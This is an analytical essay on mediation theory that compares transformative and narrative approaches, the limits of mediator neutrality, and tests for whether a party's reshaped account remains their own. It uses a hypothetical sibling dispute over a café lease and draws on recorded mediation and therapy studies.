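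The case for narrative mediation is stronger when both parties take the same thing for granted. If Dana and Ravi both assume that risks are a brother's business, neither is likely to mention that assumption, and a mediator who only follows them won't raise it. They could become calmer, clearer and more open to each other, and still agree on terms that leave Ravi in charge.

### The argument against mixing

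A mediator might reasonably want to use both methods, for instance by reflecting for an hour and then asking about the flood. Dupuis says this "mix and match" is common, and *Mediator as Peacemaker* proposes using narrative techniques to pursue transformative aims for the sake of justice. Bush and Folger think combining the methods is a mistake, and they consider not having convinced more of the field one of their failures.

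They argue that a mediator's practices should follow from a purpose, and the purpose from beliefs about people and conflict. A mediator who takes techniques from models with different premises has no consistent way to choose between them when they conflict. Suppose the mediator faithfully reflects "He's a liar", and Dana concludes that she can say whatever she likes here. Ten minutes later the mediator asks about the flood. Dana may now suspect that the mediator listened only to soften her up for this question.

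Della Noce and colleagues add that mediators who see their techniques as free of theory still have a theory, one they have not examined. They are also wary of theories that mediators borrow from therapy, because these were designed for other purposes. This worry plainly applies to narrative mediation, though they do not discuss it here. Boserup reports that when his students tried to mediate in one style with the ideology of another, it did not work, but he does not describe what went wrong.

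John Lande, an American law professor, disagrees. In *Real Mediation Systems to Help Parties and Mediators Achieve Their Goals* (2022), he contends that the traditional models oversimplify what mediators do and combine elements that need not go together. He collected accounts from ten mediators and found that each had developed a different set of routines based on their own values, cases and experience. In a comment on Lande's blog post about the dispute, *Bush's and Lande's Differing Perspectives of Mediation Theory*, the community mediator Mark Kleiman objects that his own toolbox came from mentors in several fields and is nevertheless "an integrated whole".

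Bush himself supplies some evidence for Lande's side. He notes that facilitative mediators appear to be using more reflection, and cites research that found this in Maryland courts. If reflection is useful to mediators who want a settlement, it isn't tied to one set of premises. A narrative mediator can also reflect Dana's words before asking about the lease. Bush and Folger are more convincing about purposes than about techniques, because a mediator cannot honestly promise to go wherever Dana and Ravi lead while saving the flood to bring up later.

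They also say that responsible practice needs coherent premises, not just "what works". No combination of approaches has been shown to help people reliably, and a coherent model at least lets a mediator explain each choice. If a combination did reliably help people, the need for coherence would be a weak reason to withhold it.

Bush makes his most practical argument in *Beyond the Toolbox*, the article that Lande was answering. He says that distinct models let mediators tell people in advance what they are offering, so that clients can choose and regulators can check that clients get what was offered. This is a good argument for disclosure, but mediators do not seem to disclose their models much. Boserup noticed that mediators in all three of the styles he studied apparently gave the parties no choice of style. Dupuis remembers enrolling for a diploma in conflict resolution and being taught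 insight mediation, which the publicity had not mentioned. If a future mediator can begin training without knowing which model it teaches, Dana and Ravi are unlikely to know that they should ask which model their mediator uses.

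## Whether any mediator can avoid shaping the story

Bush and Pope would call it steering if a narrative mediator brought Dana back to the flood after she had chosen to talk about the lease. A narrative mediator can answer that transformative mediators steer too, because nobody can mediate without doing so. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Whenever mediators ask a question or sum up, they select some of what the parties have said and leave out the rest.
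2. This selection shapes the story that the parties go on to tell.
3. No mediator, therefore, merely follows the parties.
4. Since mediators will shape the story anyway, they should do it openly and with care.

It is hard to dispute that mediators are selective. *Mediator as Peacemaker* lists ways mediators influence a session, drawn from a textbook by Christopher Moore. They include controlling the agenda, choosing when to disclose an offer and deciding who may sit at the table. Transformative mediators leave most of this to the parties. But if Dana talks for five minutes about the lease, the overdraft, their mother and the staff, even a transformative mediator can repeat only some of it back to her, in some order, and Ravi will notice what came first.

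The claim that selection shapes the parties' stories needs evidence, and the best evidence comes from researchers who recorded mediators at work.

### Recordings of mediators at work

*Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) draws on more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts, but mainly on interviews with 15 mediators. The mediators had trouble explaining their own neutrality. They felt a need for standards of fairness but could not name any. Several linked neutrality to empowerment, but when pressed to define empowerment, they went back to talking about power, justice and hidden interests.

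Cobb and Rifkin assumed from the start that neutrality is something mediators do in conversation, by managing the parties' stories, rather than a quality a mediator can have. Their study could not have found a neutral mediator in the ordinary sense, so it does not prove that none exists. The interviews do show that experienced mediators can practise neutrality for years without a clear idea of what it requires.

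The better-known finding from the recorded sessions is that the party who speaks first has an advantage. Cobb and Rifkin published it in a companion article, which the law professor Isabelle Gunning summarises in *Diversity Issues in Mediation* (1995). In the case she retells, a school bus driver was in dispute with a nine-year-old passenger. The driver spoke first. She described the boy's increasingly disruptive behaviour, which ended with him pushing her, and presented herself as the adult who had tried everything. The boy replied only that her account of the push was untrue, so the rest of her story, in which he was the unruly child, went unchallenged.

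His mother did better. She brought in new characters, the school officials who had failed to keep her informed about her son's problems, and made them the culprits instead. But the final agreement did not include her version.

Gunning explains that the story people repeat most often, usually the first one told, tends to provide the framework for any agreement. Mediators can add to the repetition without meaning to. Asking the boy "What did the other party say?", for example, sounds even-handed but makes him repeat the driver's complaint.

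The case cannot show how much of the driver's advantage came from speaking first. She was also an adult with a responsible job, and the boy told his story less coherently, as Cobb and Rifkin acknowledged. He might have done badly even if he had spoken first.

Mediators can also favour one outcome by what they choose to pursue. In 1989, David Greatbatch and Robert Dingwall described a strategy they had observed among divorce mediators, which they called *selective facilitation*. The mediator encourages discussion that leads towards one settlement and lets discussion of another lapse, without openly recommending either. Cobb and Rifkin cite this work as evidence that mediators shape agreements. Greatbatch and Dingwall called their observations preliminary, and the fact that some divorce mediators use this strategy does not show that every mediator must.

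### A complaint on film

*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) examines a session in which a party objected to the mediator's influence. The session was one of 30 mediations filmed for a study of how people reach agreement. Sheila said she had lent Doreen, whom she knew from work, $250 and a CD player and had got neither back. Doreen denied borrowing the money or having the player, and said Sheila had invented the claim to stay in Doreen's life.

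The mediator opened by asking Sheila, "What's been going on?", then offered Doreen "a chance to respond" and to say what had happened "as she sees it". Sheila could therefore tell her story, while Doreen had to defend herself.

The mediator continued to treat the two women differently. When Sheila hesitated, the mediator helped her with questions, such as whether the two women had been good friends. Doreen spoke fluently and got less help, and most of the mediator's questions to her tested her story against Sheila's. The mediator summed up Sheila's story and immediately asked for a receipt for the CD player, as if the loan were settled. She invited Sheila to add anything else she wanted, but asked Doreen only for anything "new". She told Sheila that it must be frustrating, but when Doreen described the stress of having five children, three grandchildren and Sheila's problems as well, the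 mediator said they should not go back to repeating themselves.

Doreen eventually asked why the mediator thought it was all "just oh so stressful for Sheila" and not for her. The mediator, an experienced professional, denied taking sides, argued the point and ended the hearing. She said nobody had accused her of this before.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that the mediator was trying to support Sheila, who seemed less able to take part. Sheila had fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoken in a monotone. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the tape. They also say they are asking why Doreen perceived bias, not whether the mediator was biased. A single hearing that went wrong is weak evidence of how often this happens.

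The case is still good evidence that a mediator can easily bias a conversation. The mediator used ordinary techniques but caused trouble by using them differently with each woman. Garcia and colleagues count "So you're saying" as a sign of scepticism, especially in the tone the mediator used. Transformative mediators often begin a reflection with almost the same words. Said in the wrong tone, "You're saying he's a liar" could suggest to Dana that the mediator doubts her, and to Ravi that the mediator is on his side.

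The hearing also suggests that a mediator can avoid much of this influence. Garcia and colleagues propose telling the second speaker that it is her turn to say what happened, as the first speaker did. They also suggest letting both parties make a short statement before either tells the full story, or having them build a timeline together, one event at a time. Each would still affect what the parties said but would probably favour the first speaker less.

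### How a description changes an answer

Stokoe's recordings let us examine the effect of a mediator's words more closely, because the caller answers within seconds. People in neighbour disputes rarely rang to ask for mediation, so mediators had to explain it to them. One mediator described its principles, saying the service would not take sides or decide who was right. The caller was silent for two and a half seconds and then said she didn't think her neighbour would cooperate.

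Another mediator took a caller through the steps of the process. The service would write to the neighbour, visit the caller and the neighbour separately, and eventually bring them together round a table. The caller murmured agreement as the mediator spoke, but when asked whether this might be helpful, was unsure about seeing the neighbour at all. The mediator then said "but you'd be willing" to see two mediators just to talk about it, and the caller answered "Oh of course" before the mediator had finished.

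Stokoe points out that this last remark described what kind of person the caller was. Someone who has just complained about a difficult neighbour has good reason to want to appear the reasonable one. In narrative terms, the mediator made a position call, and the caller gladly accepted it.

A third call had the opposite result. The mediator gave the caller the reason to refuse by mentioning that the neighbour could always say no, and the caller then decided that mediation was not going to work.

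Stokoe studied several hundred calls and reports that callers are more likely to agree to mediation when mediators ask whether they are willing or assume that they are. Her article illustrates the pattern with extracts but gives no rates, and the mediators did not vary their wording at random. The callers were also only deciding whether to mediate, which is very different from changing how they see a brother. Still, the calls show that a mediator's wording can influence a party's decision before mediation begins, even while the mediator remains impartial about the dispute.

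A mediator's silence can also influence the parties. In the recorded session about the garden, Gary interrupted to agree with the mediator's rules, which included not interrupting. The mediator could have commented or asked the others whether they agreed, but carried on. Stokoe suggests that the parties were already learning from this how the mediators would treat interruptions. Gary soon interrupted again, with his accusation about the bike.

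### From some influence to equal influence

These studies support the claim that a mediator's selections can shape what parties say. The conclusion that no mediator merely follows the parties is more ambiguous. It is true if merely following means having no effect at all, but transformative mediators can accept it in that sense. In *Mediation and Social Justice*, Bush and Folger acknowledge strong evidence that mediators can influence and even control what parties decide, but argue that mediation can be compatible with social justice, depending on mediators' practices.

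The legal scholar Trina Grillo argued that mediators impose unwritten rules, requiring parties to be rational and reasonable and to talk about the future, and that these rules make it harder for women to assert their needs. A mediator who follows Bush and Pope's advice and lets the parties argue about the past will not impose these rules, but will still influence the parties in other ways.

The evidence does not show that all mediators steer the parties to about the same degree. Any wording of a survey question may affect the answers a little, but pollsters still avoid leading questions and look for the wording that influences people least. Mediators can likewise look for the wording that steers the parties least.

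Mediators can influence the story to different degrees. Reflecting Dana's accusation adds almost nothing to it, while asking what the hidden lease has been doing to her and Ravi adds a good deal. If the mediator then asks about the flood, returns to it after Dana has ignored it and writes it into a note for her to take home, the mediator has contributed far more to the story than a reflection would. None of these studies compared narrative with transformative mediators, so this is a judgement about the two methods, not a measured difference.

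Influence can also favor one story over another, and the transformative mediator's position is harder to defend on this point. Because reflection repeats what people have already said, it tends to preserve the story they arrived with, unless they hear something in it that they want to change. If one party has a more coherent story, as Cobb argued is common, faithful reflection gives that story another hearing and may help that party without the mediator choosing to.

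Some kinds of influence are easier to correct than others. Dana can tell at once if a reflection is wrong, but she is less likely to notice what a question about "the two of you" assumes. She would have to reject the assumption before answering, which people seldom do when someone is being kind to them. Reflection poses a different problem for Ravi. He can hear that the mediator has repeated the accusation accurately, but that doesn't help him if the accusation is unfair.

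The best transformative reply is that following the parties is a matter of degree and that mediators can get better at it, for example by asking whether a summary has missed anything. They will still have some effect on the conversation, as a careful interpreter does, without becoming one of the speakers.

### Neutral about what

The law professor Joseph Stulberg defends neutrality differently, arguing in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (2012) that a mediator can and must be neutral about the outcome but must not be neutral about the process.

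He distinguishes neutrality from impartiality with a dispute over paint. A tenant withholds two months' rent because her landlord painted the flat white instead of the dark blue she says they agreed on. In most American jurisdictions, the wrong colour is not a legal defence for withholding rent. A mediator who told her to pay would be impartial if she would say the same to any tenant in that position, but she would not be neutral, because she would have decided how the dispute should end. Left to themselves, the landlord and tenant might agree that the tenant can paint the flat blue if she later pays to have it repainted, and the landlord might forgive the unpaid rent.

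A mediator can be neutral in this way without being passive. Stulberg sees no merit in passive mediators, who often exasperate the parties. He wants mediators who know something about the subject and can question whether a proposal is realistic. They may ask a father why the official child support guidelines should not determine what he pays, as long as they leave the answer to the parents. They should also insist on a fair process, and Stulberg would refuse to mediate if the arrangements gave other people with a significant stake no real say.

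The argument that neutrality is impossible does not refute him, because it is about the effects of what mediators do, while his definition is about what they are trying to achieve. A mediator can affect Dana with every question and still have no preference about whether she sells her half of the café.

But the same mediator may have a strong preference about the story. A narrative mediator could be equally content with a sale or a renewed partnership and still hope that Dana will stop thinking of Ravi as a liar by nature. This mediator would meet Stulberg's requirement of neutrality about the outcome. But the outcome is probably less open than it looks, because Dana is less likely to sell if she comes to see the lease as a lapse in a good partnership.

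One of Stulberg's conditions for a fair process is that people with fundamentally different values can take part without first changing their perspective. Williams and Winslade advise putting off negotiation until the parties have an alternative story. That may be sensible timing, but requiring it would violate Stulberg's condition, because Dana is entitled to negotiate over the lease while still believing that her brother is a liar.

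Stulberg also rejects the defence that a pushy mediator does no harm because the parties can always say no. He observes that this defence would excuse almost any conduct. Narrative mediators need to take his objection seriously, since they often say they only ask questions and that the parties are free to reject what the questions suggest.

### Silence and the stronger party

Gunning gives the most important reason for a mediator to intervene in a story. People make their accounts believable by drawing on stories their listeners already know, and some groups have far fewer favourable stories to draw on than others. A mediator who treats the two accounts alike leaves this inequality in place, and Gunning concludes that the mediator's silence benefits the more powerful party.

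Gunning's example is a mediation in Los Angeles between residents and the Latino day labourers who waited for work on their streets. The residents complained that some of the men drank, urinated on lawns and insulted people. During one session, a resident said the workers were being "herded" into the neighbourhood. Gunning reads the word as comparing the workers to animals, a comparison that came easily because of what people already believed about illegal immigrants.

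A mediator who said nothing would let the resident's comparison of the labourers to cattle stand, and one who reflected it faithfully would repeat it. A narrative mediator could ask how the men came to be there each morning and what they were hoping for. These questions would not accuse the resident of anything, but they would give the labourers something better to answer than the comparison.

A labourer answered it himself, describing with pride, through an interpreter, how he had supported his family for years by hard daily work. A few residents seemed moved, while others looked determined not to be. The dispute soon went back to the politicians, who passed an ordinance against loitering. The most promising moment in Gunning's account came when a party told his own story, as a transformative mediator would have hoped, but it came too late or counted for too little to change the result.

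Gunning cites a preliminary study from New Mexico that compared mediation with small claims court. Relative to white parties, minority parties did worse in mediation than in court, yet they were more satisfied with mediation than white parties were. She suggests they may have valued the chance to speak in their own voices. The study supports her concern about unfair outcomes but does not show that unequal stories caused them. It also means that a party's satisfaction is poor evidence of fair treatment by the mediator.

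### Bush's objection

Bush had considered this kind of intervention in a 1994 study of ethical dilemmas that Florida mediators faced, which Gunning discusses at length. In one case, a divorcing husband wrongly believed that the family home was legally his and was bullying his wife into accepting this. Bush thought the mediator could ask whether both spouses understood the terms and consequences of the settlement, but that going further would risk the mediator's neutrality and reduce the parties' self-determination.

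In another case, a wife believed her husband had a dangerous mental condition. The mediator knew of family therapy research that described his behaviour as a normal reaction to divorce. Bush worried that even telling her this would be "inherently directive or controlling".

Gunning replies that nobody can exercise self-determination without adequate information or while someone is bullying them. She is right about the house, because the wife's choice would be neither free nor informed. The wife may also need a lawyer more than a better conversation.

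But this does not justify everything that Gunning's argument might be used to support. The wife can check who owns the house, but she has no similar way to check a mediator's suggestion that she has absorbed the idea that property belongs to men, and the mediator's authority may make that suggestion hard to resist. Giving someone a missing fact usually helps them judge for themselves. An interpretation can also help, but it can instead replace their judgement with the mediator's.

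The case of the husband's mental state is harder than either Gunning or Bush acknowledges. The mediator would be offering information, as Gunning wants, but it would make the husband seem ordinarily unhappy rather than frightening. If the mediator were wrong, the wife could get hurt. Bush's caution is much more convincing here than in the case of the house, although the mediator could reasonably suggest that the wife ask someone qualified to assess him.

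A mediator must also decide who is weaker. In the bus case, the driver spoke first and had higher status. At the café, these advantages may be divided. Dana spoke first and has the simpler story, but if both assume that a brother should take the business risks, Ravi has the advantage when they discuss the second site. A mediator who tried to strengthen Ravi's story could weaken Dana's say over the money. The mediator in Sheila and Doreen's case may have made a similar mistake by giving extra help to the woman who already had the advantage of speaking first.

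Gunning accepts much of this. She concedes that mediators who intervene will probably bring in their own view of the world, and she reports Grillo's concern that they may share the assumptions that put women at a disadvantage. She proposes looking for values that everyone in the room accepts. She describes Navajo peacemakers, who are often relatives of the parties and openly teach them how their conduct measures up to Navajo values. These peacemakers shape the story a great deal, but the parties know which values are being applied and are supposed to share them. Dana and Ravi would not know which values a professional they met that morning was applying.

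### Harper's combination

Gunning suggested that mediators introduce equality and justice as shared aims at the start, much as they already ask people to be honest and not to interrupt. In *Mediator as Peacemaker* (2006), Christopher Harper finds this proposal valuable but vague, and tries to give it a method. He proposes that mediators use narrative techniques to expose the assumptions that put one party at a disadvantage, examine the roles the parties assign each other, and help them build a new story.

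The techniques suit part of the task well. A mediator who notices the word "herded" can ask where the assumption behind it came from, and so respond without lecturing the resident or ignoring the labourers.

They suit the rest of it less well. Harper wants the new story to be "conflict-free", or at least to contain less conflict, but a disadvantaged party may need the conflict. The labourers wanted somewhere to find work. If a mediation had produced a warm story about hard-working neighbours and the ordinance had passed anyway, the residents would have felt better about a result that still harmed the men. A mediator who is good at reconciling people may forget that a fairer story does not guarantee a fairer settlement.

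Harper admits that mediators who intervene could overreach and replace the parties' views with their own. He answers that staying silent is also a form of bias, and that trying to secure a just result is not the kind of bias that should worry mediators. This answer is too easy, because mediators who misjudge a dispute will also believe they are working for justice, as Sheila and Doreen's mediator may have when she set out to help the weaker party.

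### How much of the argument survives

Mediators cannot avoid choosing what to focus on, and their choices can affect what people say and decide, although the evidence does not show how large or lasting the effect on a party's story usually is. Even a mediator who tries to follow the parties influences them to some extent. But it is false, or at least unsupported, that a careful transformative mediator influences them as much as a narrative mediator does.

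The recommendation to shape stories openly therefore needs another premise, that leaving the parties' accounts alone would do more harm than trying to change them. Gunning makes a good case for this when a familiar prejudice lends support to one side's account. The case is weaker when two people on roughly equal terms disagree about what a shared history means. A mediator in that situation still has good reason to keep their influence on the story small, even if they cannot avoid it.

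The most useful word in the recommendation is "openly", though being open requires more of mediators than it may seem to. Garcia and colleagues suggest telling parties in advance that the mediator may treat them differently, and letting either party stop the session to question how it is going. A narrative mediator could similarly tell Dana, "I keep asking about the flood because I wonder whether it fits with what you've said about Ravi. Would you like to talk about that, or would you rather stay with the lease?" Dana would then know what the mediator was doing and could refuse.

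A party might find the mediator's question harder to answer freely once she knows what the mediator hopes for. But the mediator has that hope whether or not they disclose it, and she can resist a suggestion more easily when she can see it. Disclosure cannot protect her from an assumption that neither of them has noticed.

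## When a new story is still the party's own

Suppose Dana accepts the mediator's invitation to talk about the flood, and an hour later says of her brother, "He isn't a liar. He panicked." The words are hers, but she might never have said them if the mediator had not brought up the flood. It matters whose account this is, because she may now use it to decide whether to stay in business with Ravi.

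Having had help doesn't settle whether an account is Dana's own. Her first account had contributors too, perhaps including friends who took her side and a family that liked to tell how Ravi got away with things. If an account belonged to a person only when nobody else had contributed, nobody would have one. It is more useful to distinguish *co-authorship*, in which others contribute to an account that the person makes their own, from *substitution*, in which a helper's account replaces the person's own without the person truly adopting it. An observer may be unable to tell them apart, because in both cases Dana says that Ravi panicked.

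### Two views of agency

Transformative mediators look for a party's agency in the party's present understanding. Dana exercises agency when she gets clear about her views of her brother Ravi and acts on them. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to judge whether her understanding is good enough. But other people may have shaped much of that understanding. If she grew up hearing that Ravi had the head for business, a mediator who faithfully follows Dana may be following her parents' view.

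Narrative mediators think agency also depends on which stories a person is able to tell. In *Utilising discursive positioning in counselling*, Winslade (2005) argues that people gain agency by repositioning themselves within a discourse, even though they cannot abolish it. Dana cannot get rid of the idea that men take the risks in a family business, but she can stop speaking as the sister to whom things happen and start speaking as a co-owner who is entitled to see the figures. This would probably help her, since Ravi can respond more usefully to a demand for figures than to "He's a liar".

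A new position does not always help the party, though. If the mediator's questions led Dana to speak as the understanding sister, she would have repositioned herself but might find it harder to complain than before. Winslade can trace such shifts in a transcript, but the transcript does not show whether the speaker would have chosen them. Widening also has no obvious stopping point, since the mediator can always suggest another story and chooses which one to suggest. Whichever view of agency a mediator holds, they need some way to tell whether Dana has adopted an account or merely gone along with it.

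### Co-authors and counterstories

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that people understand their own and others' actions by placing them in a story. In the chapter that JAGL (2020) reproduces in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*, he writes that people are at most co-authors of their own stories, and sometimes less. He means that each of us is the main character in our own drama and a minor one in other people's, and that these dramas constrain each other. People who help with the telling are not his main concern. Dana may be the heroine of her own story and the obstacle in Ravi's. So neither can settle the story of their relationship alone, and a mediator should be wary of any version that only one of them could live with.

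MacIntyre also insists that the stories people tell "aspire to truth". Medieval writers presented Archbishop Thomas Becket as a saint, an Icelandic saga presented him as a saga hero, and a modern historian presented him as a figure in a tragedy. MacIntyre thinks it makes sense to ask which of them was right, and he chooses the historian. He gives little argument for this choice, and others could read Becket's life differently. But it is fair to ask the same question about the café. The lease could belong to a story of betrayal, of a failed rescue or of muddle, and the choice should depend on what Ravi did as well as on which story the parties like best.

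Hilde Lindemann Nelson holds that a person's identity consists partly of how others see them. She argues in *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair* that when a dominant group shares stories that mark certain people as morally inferior, those people cannot exercise their agency freely and may lose important social goods, their self-respect or both. Her remedy is the *counterstory*, which portrays such people as competent moral agents. Nelson (2000), in *Injured identities, narrative repair*, defines it as "a purposive act of moral definition". One of her main examples, which Perring retells in *Damaged Identities*, a review of the book, concerns hospital nurses whose experience counted for little when others made decisions about care. Some of them won more recognition by meeting and comparing their experiences.

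Nelson allows people to develop a counterstory on someone else's behalf, which partly supports the narrative mediator. But her counterstories resist an unjust story about a group, whereas narrative mediators use the term for any alternative story, including one that reconciles two people. If the family has always treated Dana as the one who keeps the books, a counterstory would present her as someone who can judge a lease, and telling it might well worsen her quarrel with Ravi. Ravi cannot answer Dana's complaint that "He hid the lease from me" with a counterstory of his own, because the complaint is about something he did.

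Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy argue that people learn from others how to direct their own lives and continue to need others who will take their decisions seriously, so being autonomous does not mean deciding alone. *Counter the Counterstory* even treats other people's recognition and response as part of what it is to be a person. On this view, a mediator's help does not in itself threaten Dana's autonomy. The mediator should worry about the conditions in which she receives it, such as whether she can disagree without losing the mediator's goodwill or having Ravi retaliate at work.

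### People who do not live by stories

In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the psychological claim that people experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they should. He describes himself as *Episodic*. He remembers his past but doesn't feel that the self he is now was there, and he doesn't experience his life as a narrative. *Diachronic* people naturally feel that the same self was there in the past and will be there in the future. Strawson thinks that treating a narrative outlook as necessary for a good life distresses people who lack one and could be destructive in psychotherapy.

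Strawson's evidence comes mostly from his own experience and from writers he considers Episodic, so it does not show how many such people there are. But he only needs some to exist to refute a claim about everyone. Lukić (2024) replies that Strawson's argument limits the narrative view of the self without offering a real alternative. Even that limit is useful to a mediator, because if Ravi is Episodic, he may have nothing to say about what the flood reveals about him and Dana as partners. If he makes something up to be polite, the mediator will have given him both a story and the supposed need for one. The mediator should be willing to help him settle the lease without either.

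Ravi can owe Dana an explanation even if he is Episodic and does not see his life as a story. Strawson accepts that his own past has special moral relevance to him now. Strawson's objection is also weaker against mediation than against theories about the shape of a whole life, because a mediator usually asks about one relationship and a few events.

### How therapists change clients' accounts

Conversation researchers call a professional's restatement of what someone has told them a *formulation*. It may keep some of what the person said, drop some and change the rest. Davis (1986), in *The process of problem (re)formulation in psychotherapy*, studied a therapy client who was a full-time housewife and mother. Madill (1995) summarises the case in *Developing a discourse analytic approach to change processes in psychodynamic-interpersonal psychotherapy*. In the first session, the woman described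 troubles with her pregnancy, her position at home and the inequalities in her marriage. Her therapist turned these into a problem with talking about her feelings, first defining that problem, then gathering evidence for it, and finally obtaining her consent to work on it.

Davis wanted to show what feminist critics meant when they complained that therapy reduces social problems to personal shortcomings. The pattern seems fairly common. Young's *Problem Construction in Psychotherapy* reviews qualitative research on first sessions and describes therapists and clients reshaping the client's account into a problem that therapy can treat.

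In one case from Madill's own study, the client resisted. She was in her forties, with a full-time job, two young children and a partner who often visited the wife he had separated from. One problem she wanted help with was "difficulty shouldering all the responsibility at home". In the second session she said that her partner spent "an awful lot of time" at his wife's, while she collected the children, made their tea and stoked the cooker. The therapist replied, "So he is spending time with her." He kept the visits but dropped the amount of time, which made a complaint about housework sound like jealousy. She answered that her partner only went to visit, but to her it was a lot of time.

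In the sixth session, they discussed why she did not talk to her partner about her difficulties with their elder child. The therapist suggested that she felt alone with the problem and expected no support. She said she was "more frightened of being condemned", and explained that she meant for reacting too strongly, not for being a bad mother. The therapist agreed and helped her find a word, but then told her that this was guilt once again and traced it to a sense that she was "blameworthy as a mother". Guilt is her own feeling, so this interpretation left out the partner who might condemn her. It also brought back the explanation she had just ruled out.

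The client had objected both times, but indirectly, as people usually do when they want a conversation to remain cooperative. The second time, the therapist treated what she said as another sign of her guilt. Before each session she rated how much the problem at home bothered her, and her rating was five out of seven before both the first and last sessions. Madill suspects that the client and therapist's failure to agree on the problem contributed to the poor result. This is plausible, but Madill chose the case because it had gone badly, and a single case cannot rule out other explanations. The client's account was not neutral either, since it blamed a partner who was not there to answer.

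Other clients accept a changed account without objection. Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005), in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, quote a man who told his therapist that he wanted more freedom to go sailing, go walking and meet people. The therapist summed this up as wanting to fill the day with things he loved doing "when you get your life sorted out". After half a second, the man quietly said yes, accepting a condition that the therapist had added.

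Antaki and colleagues point out that paraphrases are not neutral, which is hard to notice because they seem to give clients their own words back. They also found therapists using paraphrases to get a confused history straight, so paraphrases do not always distort. But speakers generally expect agreement after a paraphrase, so a quiet yes is weak evidence that a person has adopted it. In mediation, the other party also hears the yes and may treat it as a concession.

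### Four tests

These arguments and recordings suggest four questions to ask about an account that a party has formed with someone's help. The questions are this report's own synthesis, not an established assessment tool, and nobody has checked whether mediators would apply them consistently.

1. *Source:* whose events, words and values is the account made from?
2. *Refusal:* could the party reject or alter it?
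3. *Endorsement:* would the party stand by it later, knowing how it arose?
4. *Truth:* does it fit the facts, including those that the party or the helper would rather omit?

A patient's comments in ACAT's *Whose Reformulation is it Anyway?* show why it matters who words a new story. In cognitive analytic therapy, the therapist usually writes a letter setting out the patient's difficulties, but this patient wrote it instead. The patient felt that somebody else's words could never create the same sense of ownership, even if they meant the same thing. Still, a story can come partly from the therapist and partly from the patient. In one of the successful therapies that Madill studied, a woman felt guilty about placing her mother, who had dementia, in permanent care. The therapist introduced the idea that it was legitimate to meet her own needs, but he built on something she had already implied,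 that looking after her mother contributed to her depression. This kind of addition seems closer to writing the story with her than to replacing it.

The test of refusal is met only if refusing an account changes what the mediator does next. A chance to object is not enough, because Madill's other client did object and the therapist absorbed her objection into the account. Since agreeing is usually easier than objecting, "What have I got wrong?" is a better question than "Is that right?" The mediator could also offer Dana two different summaries and let her reject both.

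A new story is a party's own only if they would still endorse it knowing how it arose. Dana should be able to learn that the mediator kept returning to the flood, hoping she would soften, and still think her new view of Ravi is sound. If learning this would make her feel manipulated, she has not really adopted that view. A mediator cannot run this test during the session, but can explain the method and suggest that Dana wait a week before signing anything.

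It is less obvious that truth belongs on the list, because people can hold false beliefs that are entirely their own. If Dana deceives herself about Ravi, the mistake is hers. But if she bases her decision on an account that the mediator helped build and knew was false, the mediator has taken part of the decision away from her. The more a mediator knew about what an account left out, the more its falsity counts against calling it the party's own.

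### Three accounts of the lease

Dana's opening words, "He's a liar and he has always walked all over me", are her own, since no mediator proposed them and she is free to take them back. She may or may not stand by them when she is calmer. They are partly true, because Ravi did deceive her, but "always" leaves out the flood. A mediator who protected this account simply because it was Dana's would be protecting an exaggeration along with a justified complaint.

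Now suppose the mediator says, "It sounds as though there was a miscommunication about the second site, at a stressful time for you both." Ravi is relieved, and Dana, who is tired, nods. The stress may well come from what they both said, but the mediator added "miscommunication". Dana could have rejected the word, but she would have seemed unreasonable in front of someone who was being kind to them both. She might repeat it for a few days and then realise that it does not describe what happened to her.

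The main problem with the word "miscommunication" is that it is false. A miscommunication is a failed attempt to make something understood, and for six weeks Ravi made no attempt because he feared that Dana would refuse. The word also makes Dana half responsible for the lack of a conversation that Ravi prevented. It could lead them to a poor agreement too, because people who have misunderstood each other may only need to talk more clearly, while someone whose partner has concealed a debt may need access to the accounts and a veto over new leases.

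The third account is the note that Dana and Ravi might write together: "In the flood we told each other bad news the same day. Ravi didn't do that with the lease. We both want to do it from now on." The events and the promise are theirs, although the mediator's questions made the flood prominent. The middle sentence slightly understates what happened, because "didn't do that" could describe a man who forgot. If Dana replaces it with "Ravi hid the lease from me for six weeks", and Ravi accepts the change, the note passes the test of truth more easily, and Dana has shown that she can alter it. She would also be more likely to stand by it in a month.

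The note still depends on what they remember of the flood. Strawson calls falsifying one's past without realising it *revision*. He thinks almost all narrative thinking about one's life is prone to it, though not necessarily so. Some people revise in their own favour, but others do it to their own disadvantage, or only because they want a coherent story. He mentions John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon during the Watergate scandal. Tapes later showed that Dean was broadly right about each person's position but often wrong about what they had said. Dana and Ravi could honestly misremember nightly talks about money, especially after an hour of questions that invite them to find a pattern. The mediator could suggest that they check their messages from that week before they rely on the story.

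### The objection from truth

Critics can use the miscommunication story to object to narrative mediation as a whole. If mediators judge a new story by whether the parties prefer it to the old one, they will sometimes help people feel better by accepting a story about something that did not happen.

One could reply that no account is the single true one, and MacIntyre gives this some support. He argues that describing human actions without any narrative order produces something like Samuel Johnson's travel notes, which read as disjointed pieces of a possible story. Even a bare list of dates about the lease would be a selection. But this shows only that several accounts may fit the facts. "Ravi was frightened" and "Ravi was disloyal" could both be true of those six weeks, but "Ravi tried to tell her" could not be. Testing for truth therefore rules out some stories, and the mediator can leave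 the choice among the rest to the parties.

A better reply is Winslade's requirement that the new story include the significant events of the old one. But he wants those events to make sense to both parties, and both might accept a version that plays down the worst of them. A mediator who wants an agreement may accept it too. The test therefore has to cover facts that the helper would rather omit, as well as those that embarrass Ravi.

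The test also protects people who are not in the room. The woman whose mother had dementia got better with the help of an account in which having her mother at home had partly caused her illness. The account may have been accurate, but her mother could not dispute it. A story can help the person who tells it and still be unfair to somebody else, and the other three tests would not detect this.

### When the tests disagree

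The tests of source and truth conflict when a party's own account includes other people's contempt for them. *Master Narratives, Self-Simulation, and the Healing of the Self* discusses what Nelson calls "infiltrated consciousness", in which people have absorbed a society's demeaning story about people like them. Suppose Dana says that she is no good at business. The words are her own, and nobody in the room suggested them. The mediator's doubt comes from someone else, but it may be closer to the truth.

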